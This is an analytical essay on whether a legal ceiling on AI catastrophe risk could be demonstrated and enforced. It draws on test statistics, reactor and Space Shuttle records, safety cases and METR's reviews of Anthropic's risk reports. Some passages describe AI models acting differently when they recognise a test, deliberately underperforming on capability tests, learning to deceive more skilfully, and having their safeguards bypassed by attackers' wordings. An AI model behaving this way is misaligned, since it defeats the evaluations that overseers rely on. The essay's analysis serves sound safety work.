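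In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued against heavy AI regulation, particularly in Europe, and said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to something closer to a ceiling. They warned that requiring approval before release could act as a "kill switch" on innovation, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. The warning was part of a debate about a White House proposal on new AI models that became public in May 2026.

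These complaints are stronger against a ceiling. Suppose the evidence for one model costs $500 million to produce. That is 1 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but a start-up with $100 million can't afford to apply. The large company's staff may also help write the test, because few other people understand the technology. A ceiling that amounts to a ban also leaves AI development to the countries that don't adopt it.

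The usual answer to the point about incumbents is to exempt small companies. X-Risk Daily reports that OpenAI supported Illinois Senate Bill 315, which applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. An exemption makes sense for paperwork but not for a ceiling, because a small company's model could kill as many people as a large company's. It would be better for the government to pay for the tests or to charge fees in proportion to revenue.

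The strictest ceilings would hurt incumbents most, since they own the models that would fail to comply. Regulatory capture is a greater danger with a moderate ceiling that only the richest companies can afford to meet.

Critics also have grounds to doubt the companies' sincerity. In a September 2026 interview with CBS News, Amodei called AI's growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Two months later, ABC News reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). This may be hypocrisy, but Russell would also expect it of a company that can't slow down alone. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes the September agreement between the main companies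 as rare and notes that other pressures to accelerate remained.

Some researchers reply that safety is an advantage in competition with China. Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that risk management belongs at the core of a competitive national strategy. Khlaaf and West argue that lower safety standards would weaken the United States, because adversaries could exploit flaws in the AI its military depends on.

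This is a good reply to Vance, but it doesn't justify a very strict ceiling in a single country. Reliable systems help a country compete, but a moratorium on its best models probably doesn't. If its rivals kept developing theirs, its citizens would face much of the same danger from foreign AI and have less say in how AI developed. The objection is therefore strong against a national ceiling that no developer can meet, but much weaker against one that the main AI powers adopt together.

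### Prohibition until AI is safe

Some people think even Russell's ceiling is too permissive, because it would allow companies to risk everyone's life for profit, provided the risk was small. Most of the people at risk never agreed to it, and no one could compensate them afterwards. On this view, no probability of extinction is acceptable, and governments should forbid superintelligence outright.

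The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is a statement from October 2025. It says the ban should stay until there is strong public support for lifting it and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause.

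The statement doesn't require the probability to be zero, and its conditions for lifting the ban suggest that it need not be. No scientist can show that a superintelligent AI has no chance of escaping control, so a scientist who calls it safe must mean that the chance is small enough, which implies a threshold. One member of the consensus might have 1 in 1,000 in mind and another 1 in a billion, and the public would not know which. Russell signed the statement and has also proposed a number, so he presumably sees no conflict between the two.

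Under Russell's ceiling alone, a company that met the number could go ahead even if most people objected, whereas the statement's condition of public support would require it to wait. That condition may be hard to meet. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64 percent of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proved safe.

Someone could still insist on a probability of exactly zero. That position avoids any threshold, but it makes the ban permanent. And if AI could help prevent extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic or an asteroid, then building it and banning it would both carry some risk of extinction, and a rule that rejects every such risk would reject both options.

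### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement about measurement and competition is about facts. Researchers might find more reliable ways to estimate AI risk, regulators could learn what compliance costs a small company, and governments could find out whether China would accept the same limit. An outsider can also check Khlaaf and West's claim that companies' standards fall below those of traditional engineering.

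Other parts of the objections concern values, so better data would not settle them. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, while Russell puts it on the people who build it. They could agree on every forecast and still disagree about this. Khlaaf and West's view that elected institutions should set the number is a claim about democracy, and the belief that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival, however good the odds, is a moral claim.

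## Can a very small probability of catastrophe be demonstrated?

Stuart Russell would require AI developers to show that the probability of extinction is below about 1 in 100 million per year. A developer could try to do this by testing its system, by arguing from what engineers know about it, or by modelling the ways a catastrophe could happen. Nuclear power and space flight provide evidence of how well such efforts work, because engineers calculated the risks in advance and their calculations can be compared with the accidents that followed.

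### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each test, and the result of one test doesn't affect the next. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the largest p that would still produce a perfect record 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

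p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tests. If it failed more often, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be less than one in 20.

Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million per year would take 300 million system-years without a failure. A million copies would have to run for 300 years, assuming that they fail independently. If the limit covers all the AI in the world together, there is only one world to observe, so the test would take 300 million years, more than four times the period since the dinosaurs died out. One failure that humanity survived would raise the requirement to about 474 million years.

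Butler and Finelli, at NASA, did a similar calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

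They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process each one quickly in a test. Software that receives one input a day could meet the same standard after about 16 months of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Chatbots can also be tested quickly, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At a tenth of a cent per request, 3 billion test requests would cost $3 million and could show a failure rate below one in a billion. But a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail about once a day.

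Finding and fixing faults is too slow to establish a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to about 1 in 1,300 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military-style command and control system that needed nearly 12 times as much testing to run less than four times as long between failures.

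### What a perfect record adds to prior belief

The 3/n rule ignores everything a tester knew beforehand. Bayesian statistics combines that prior belief with the test results, which might seem to offer a way out. Littlewood and Strigini show that it usually doesn't. For an observer who starts with no information about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

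t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing a catastrophe. On this record alone, the chance of another four years without one would be 4/8, or 50 percent, and the chance of another 96 years would be 4 percent. These figures aren't a sensible forecast, since people know much more about chatbots than how long they have been in use, but they show how little the record contributes by itself. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000, essentially has to believe it is that reliable before testing starts.

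Conservative Bayesian inference is a later method for working out how much confidence a cautious assessor can justify. The assessor states only a few prior beliefs, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this method to software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The assessor in the paper is 75 percent sure at the outset that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000.

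If the tests are independent, every success increases the assessor's confidence. But the assessor may suspect that the successes are linked, perhaps because the tests are too easy or the program that checks the answers misses failures. Confidence then rises for a while but eventually falls, because a very long perfect record starts to suggest that the tests are bad. A few isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they at least show that the tests can catch a failure.

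The result is better for software so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose the assessor is 70 percent sure that the software is perfect and gives a 10 percent chance that the successes are linked. As the perfect record grows, the justified confidence approaches a limit of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 percent. Salako and Zhao don't apply this result to self-driving cars, because nobody can expect machine-learning software for such a complicated task to be faultless. The same reasoning applies to frontier models. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to the worst-case probability that software will keep working.

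### Why tests of AI are worth less than they seem

All these calculations require tests that resemble real use. For a reactor's shutdown system, engineers can list the conditions that should trigger it and estimate how often each will occur. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended. Small differences between test and use can also matter a great deal. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

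Malicious users make the difference larger, since they look for the inputs that testers missed. Suppose one wording in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who samples wordings at random would probably not find it in a million attempts. An attacker with a program that learns from each refusal might find it in a day and post it online for anyone to use. The failure rate for random requests would then be a very poor estimate of the rate for people who want to cause harm.

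Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they also share its weaknesses and are not independent systems. Running a million copies for a year may reveal little more than running a thousand copies on the same work, and a flaw that appears in one copy can appear in all of them at once.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Jackson and colleagues list this among the worries of the 22 experts at their workshop on AI risk modelling. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind will improve the statistics without making anyone safer. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also train it to deceive more skilfully, which hides a failure that was previously visible.

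Finally, developers often change their models. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so the tester can only be sure of the repaired version after watching it run for a long time. A company that updates its model every month gets at most a month of experience with each version.

A system can be extremely reliable even if nobody can prove it in advance. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under aviation's main software standard. The 737 MAX crashes are not an exception, because the software did what its designers had specified and the problem was the specification. But aviation engineers trace each line of code to a written requirement, which can't be done for a frontier model because it has no such lines.

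In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after about 20 years. Faster computers now allowed far more tests, so doubts about the quality of the tests mattered more than their number. Requirements had also become stricter. The shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the plans for a newer design required no more than one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with engineers who would give up on probabilities for software, and with those who cite the difficulty of proof as a reason to keep certifying systems without proof. In their view, the honest options are to accept limited confidence, to set a looser requirement as an open political choice, or not to use the system.

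### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Physicists didn't need 300 million years of tests to conclude that a new particle accelerator would not destroy the Earth. They argued from theory and from what happens elsewhere in the universe. An AI developer could hope to do the same, but the argument itself might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account:

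P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The probability given in a safety report is P(X | A), since the calculation assumes that the argument is sound.

Suppose a developer's report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion per year. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent per year. The flaw then contributes:

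1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

The total probability is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report and 1,000 times Russell's ceiling. It would be about the same even if the developer claimed one in a trillion, or that a catastrophe was impossible.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

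The other figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is harder to defend. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use. For a particle accelerator it could be tiny, since a mistake in a safety report doesn't make the accelerator dangerous. For frontier AI, someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate would choose about 1 percent per year, while a sceptic would choose far less. With the same chance of a flaw, getting below Russell's ceiling would require a figure under 1 in 100,000 per year.

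When an estimate is moderate, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and could be too low by far more. Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause one. They also apply the formula to their own argument. In their main example, a report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about 1 in 10 million even if there is a 90 percent chance that their argument fails.

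One of their cases shows how a flaw can survive expert review. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared it could create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 percent chance that at least one step was wrong.

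Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety analysis. The analysis relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the visible stars, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the error was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on. An argument that AI must be safe because humanity is still here would have the same gap.

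A second argument can help a great deal if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 percent per year, this adds 1 in 100 million to the annual risk, which equals Russell's ceiling. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense old stars would still rule out a fast-growing black hole.

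An AI developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe and, separately, that it has no tendency to try. These arguments could fail together because both rely on tests, and a model could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities and behave well on tests of its tendencies. A 1 in 10,000 chance of such a shared flaw would raise the contribution to 1 in a million per year, a hundred times the ceiling.

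### Calculated and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear power has the longest record for checking calculations of rare disasters. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Three major accidents have caused severe core damage in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000.

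Calculated rates are often much lower. Since Fukushima, Japanese operators have generally reported rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million per year for older reactors they have restarted. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites makers' estimates of about 1 in 1.6 million for the French EPR and 1 in 2 million for the American AP1000.

If accidents are independent and every reactor has the same risk, it is easy to work out how surprising the record would be at different rates:

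| Core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | About 1 in 760,000 |

The record is therefore compatible with the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 but not with a world average ten times lower. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) uses Bayesian methods to compare the industry's predictions with the record. He concludes with very high confidence that the industry's analyses are wrong, and finds that reasonable assumptions about how safety standards have varied don't change this conclusion.

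People dispute what belongs in the comparison. Someone interested in American reactors might leave out Chernobyl, because Western countries never used its Soviet design for power. Others might add the partial fuel meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Old reactors also provide little evidence about new ones. The EPR and the AP1000 have not run long enough to confirm or refute a figure like 1 in 2 million. By the 3/n rule, a fleet of 100 would take 60,000 years to confirm it.

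There is also reason to expect the calculated probabilities to be too low. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that the usual methods can't account for links between the event that starts an accident and the systems that should stop it. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami it caused then flooded the backup generators.

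Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), who work for the NRC, acknowledge that accidents like Fukushima raise natural questions about the need for such calculations, but call them an important tool for supporting decisions. This is a reasonable defence of using the calculations to find a plant's weakest points, though a weaker defence of treating the final number as proof that the plant meets a limit.

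### The Space Shuttle

In the Space Shuttle's early years, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers suggested it was closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman publicised this disagreement in 1986 as a member of the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. He noted that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

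The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board, a rate of about one loss per 68 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate, the expected number of losses was 1.35, which is consistent with the two that occurred.

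Two losses are too few to estimate the true failure rate precisely, and the rate changed as NASA improved the shuttle. Near the end of the programme, NASA re-estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had probably been too optimistic at first. Before Challenger, hot gas had damaged the seals on several boosters, and managers mistakenly took the shuttle's safe return each time as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

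NASA has since become more realistic about what it can promise. According to MIRI's essay, it now accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, while about 1 percent of crewed launches have failed. The astronauts know and accept the risk.

### Risk models for AI

Several groups are trying to calculate AI risks despite the lack of accidents to count. Jackson and colleagues describe two main approaches. One of them, from researchers at SaferAI, estimates the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks as follows:

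1. The analysts choose a scenario with a particular kind of attacker, target and method.
2. They use past attacks to estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success does.
3. Experts estimate how much an AI model would change each of these numbers, given its scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.
4. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the yearly damage.

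In the scenarios the researchers modelled, AI increased the risk across the different types of attack, sometimes by making new kinds of attack possible or letting less skilled people attempt one, and sometimes by letting attackers try more often. The modelling produces a range for expected damage, which can help a government decide which defence to pay for first but doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

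The other approach, which Jackson developed with a different group, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables leading to it. It tests more directly whether a threat has crossed a chosen limit. The difficulty is the number of inputs it needs. If an outcome depends on ten true-or-false conditions, someone has to supply a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations.

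Both approaches rely heavily on expert judgement, and small errors multiply. Suppose a model multiplies five numbers, and experts know each only to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically within a factor of about 12 of the true value. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, the result can be wrong by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

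Because of this uncertainty, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors for a broad range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, instead of an exact figure. They explain that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts and can fail in new ways. They compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

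The workshop's other open problems would make it hard to use any of these models to show compliance with a ceiling:

- Participants thought many current methods produce a minimum, because they leave out some scenarios, whereas a safety limit needs a maximum.
- With no real catastrophes to compare, researchers could check the results against near misses, but there are few good records of those.
- As ordinary attackers adopt AI, researchers will lose the baseline they need to measure how much difference it makes.
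- Few people understand both AI and a field such as virology well enough to give useful estimates. Some researchers use language models as substitute experts, which means asking AI systems to judge the danger from AI systems.

The participants did see ways to make progress. Researchers can check part of a risk model with an experiment, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers complete a task. They can also build several risk models with different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but the same safeguard reduces it most in both, a government can still act on that finding.

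### Expert forecasts

The clearest figures for a single catastrophic risk come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies predictions. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answers were:

| Situation | Yearly probability | Roughly |
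| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3 percent | 1 in 330 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5 percent | 1 in 67 |
| The same AI, with strong safeguards | 0.4 percent | 1 in 250 |

The safeguards included controls on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that a model available in April 2025 already had.

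These figures are more useful than a single probability of doom because they show what would raise or lower the risk. The study could check the experts' forecast of AI ability within months, and the forecast was wrong. It has no comparable way to check the 1.5 percent. If the true probability is 1.5 percent per year, there is still an 86 percent chance of ten years without such an epidemic, so forecasters would learn very little from a decade without one.

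Taken at face value, the experts' figures imply that AI adds 0.1 percentage points of risk per year, or 1 in 1,000, even with the safeguards. That is five times the British criterion for an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people, and the AI catastrophe would be at least 2,000 times as deadly. A regulator wouldn't need a precise estimate to see that the risk exceeds that standard, because AI would meet it only if the experts had overestimated the risk by more than a factor of five.

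MIRI's essay cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was either 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

### Which limits could be tested

A law could set limits for many different harms, and the 3/n rule shows how much failure-free experience each one would need:

| Harm | Possible limit | Experience needed for 95 percent confidence |
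| --- | --- | --- |
| A model answers a forbidden type of question | 1 in 10,000 requests | 30,000 requests |
| A self-driving car has a fatal crash | 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| An AI-assisted attack kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 15,000 years |
| AI causes human extinction | 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

A regulator could test the limit on forbidden questions today. It could keep a large secret collection of requests, draw 30,000 at random and have the results within hours. To cover deliberate attacks, it could hire skilled testers and set a limit on how often they may succeed within a fixed number of hours. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for testers of that skill is probably below 1 in 100. Neither test would measure how much harm an answer could do, but another laboratory could repeat both.

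The figure for cars is close to the American average for human drivers. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 300 million miles in about seven months. The public would share the road with the cars during the test, so a regulator would have to approve them provisionally and tighten or withdraw the approval as results came in. A major software update would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

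A developer can measure how much its model would help a novice carry out an attack that kills 50 people, and how often its safeguards fail, but not how many groups would attempt such an attack. Its estimate of the yearly risk would therefore rest partly on tests and partly on argument, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the limit were 1 in 5,000, a regulator could confidently reject a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 100, but couldn't reliably tell a model with a risk of 1 in 3,000 from one with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

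A developer could only argue, not measure, that it meets a limit on the probability of extinction. If the argument is as reliable as a good scientific paper, with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the lowest figure the developer could justify is about 1 in 100,000 per year. To reach Russell's ceiling, the developer would need a second argument that holds even if everything in the first is wrong. For a frontier model, that second argument can't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

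## Could a ceiling on AI risk be enforced?

A legislature could set a ceiling on AI risk even though estimates of that risk are rough. To enforce it, a regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among developers, decide what counts as proof of compliance, have someone check that proof, and penalise companies that don't comply.

### Dividing one in a million

If society accepted a 1 in a million chance per year of an AI catastrophe, and ten developers each ran five models, an equal split would allow each model a 1 in 50 million chance per year. British officials divided the risk from Concorde's systems in the same way, but within a single aircraft rather than among competing companies.

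The sum of the shares is a valid maximum even if several models could fail for the same reason. If the only danger were a single trick that defeated the safeguards of all 50 models, the total risk would be about 1 in 50 million, well within the limit. The sum is no longer a valid maximum when a catastrophe needs more than one model. An attacker might use one company's model to design a virus and another's to evade the checks on DNA orders. Each developer could correctly report that its model alone would not have been enough. A regulator could reserve half of the limit for such combinations, which would cut each share to 1 in 100 million, but nobody knows whether half is the right amount.

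New companies would also reduce each model's share of the permitted risk. If an eleventh developer launches five models, each share has to fall from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in 55 million, so a model that was exactly at its limit becomes unlawful because another company released a product. Governments could sell a fixed number of shares, as they do with permits to emit carbon dioxide. But inspectors couldn't measure a model's risk as they measure a power station's emissions, so a developer could only argue that the risk was 1 in 50 million and not 1 in 5 million.

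Foreign developers are a bigger problem. Suppose five of the ten developers are abroad, outside the law, and their 25 models each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Together, those models add a risk of about 1 in 4,000 per year, which is 250 times the limit even if every domestic developer shuts down. A country can ban foreign models from its own market, but that won't stop a pandemic that starts elsewhere. A national law can therefore limit only the risk added by the country's own companies.

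### Safety cases for frontier models

A developer would probably use a safety case to show that a model stayed within its share. In the process described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer states the limit the model has to meet, argues from evidence that the model meets it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer examines the case before a regulator or the company's board decides whether to accept it, and the model counts as unsafe until they do.

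In their sample case, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. The case includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

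The sample evidence consists of expert consultations, capability tests, reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, and forecasts of how much better it could become. This evidence is all relevant, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000. The objective includes a number, but the evidence supports only the looser claim that the model is not dangerous. Buhl and colleagues offer the sample only as an illustration, and they say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

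Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in traditional safety engineering, make a different complaint, which is that developers mostly write AI safety cases to justify models they have already built. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one of many checks. In AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong.

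Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some AI researchers construct their arguments. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Another proposal treats arguments about a company's safety culture as relevant only to weaker systems. They suggest that the opposite could be true, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people running it.

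A developer could answer part of this criticism today by recording, for example, why it removed certain virology papers from the training data or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read. A regulator can check such decisions. But AI developers can't say how much safer either decision made the model, whereas aircraft engineers know how a thicker fan blade changes the risk of failure.

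### METR's review of Anthropic

The closest thing to an independent check on a frontier developer's safety argument comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

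The report's argument is a chain of claims about likelihood, stated in words. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. To compare this with a ceiling, a regulator would have to turn the words into numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 in 20, the safeguards work 60 percent of the time, and a badly misaligned model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of attempting a catastrophe:

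1/20 × 40/100 × 1/100 = 1/5,000 per year

These values are invented, but they fit the ordinary meaning of the words. The result is 10,000 times a share of 1 in 50 million. An argument can therefore support calling the risk "low" and still fall far short of showing that it meets a strict ceiling.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker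 than the public evidence suggested.

This kind of agreement is worrying for a regulator. The models' limited ability is a good reason to think they were safe in July, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. If the methods can't reliably detect a higher risk, the next report could reach the same conclusion when it is no longer true.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review appeared about three months after the date it assessed, so it could not have stopped Anthropic from using the models in the meantime.

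Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has since given a METR team more access, similar to an employee's, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The added access made METR better informed, but outsiders still had to take much of its judgement on trust.

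Outside reviewers do find mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reported that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the feared ability since the model's release. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

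Even a capability threshold can be hard to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on another METR investigation, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has yet worked out the standards that auditors would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that scientists with no stake in the companies can judge the evidence and developers can copy what works.

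### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Auditors usually have to rely on data from the company they are checking. In Japan, a nuclear operator misled its regulator for years with data that looked sound.

Chubu Electric shut down its Hamaoka nuclear plant at the government's request after the Fukushima accident in 2011. To restart two of the reactors, it had to show that they could withstand the strongest earthquake shaking likely at the site. The company told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. Employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted and then picked the other 19 to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion.

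The committee concluded that the falsification began by 2012 (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). Employees felt under pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Senior managers dismissed concerns that whistleblowers inside the company raised in 2019 and 2021.

The regulator had been reviewing the applications since 2014 and 2015. It began investigating after a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025. When Chubu admitted the problem in January 2026, the regulator halted the review and inspected the company's headquarters. In September the company said it would withdraw both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. Chubu submitted an improvement plan in late November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)).

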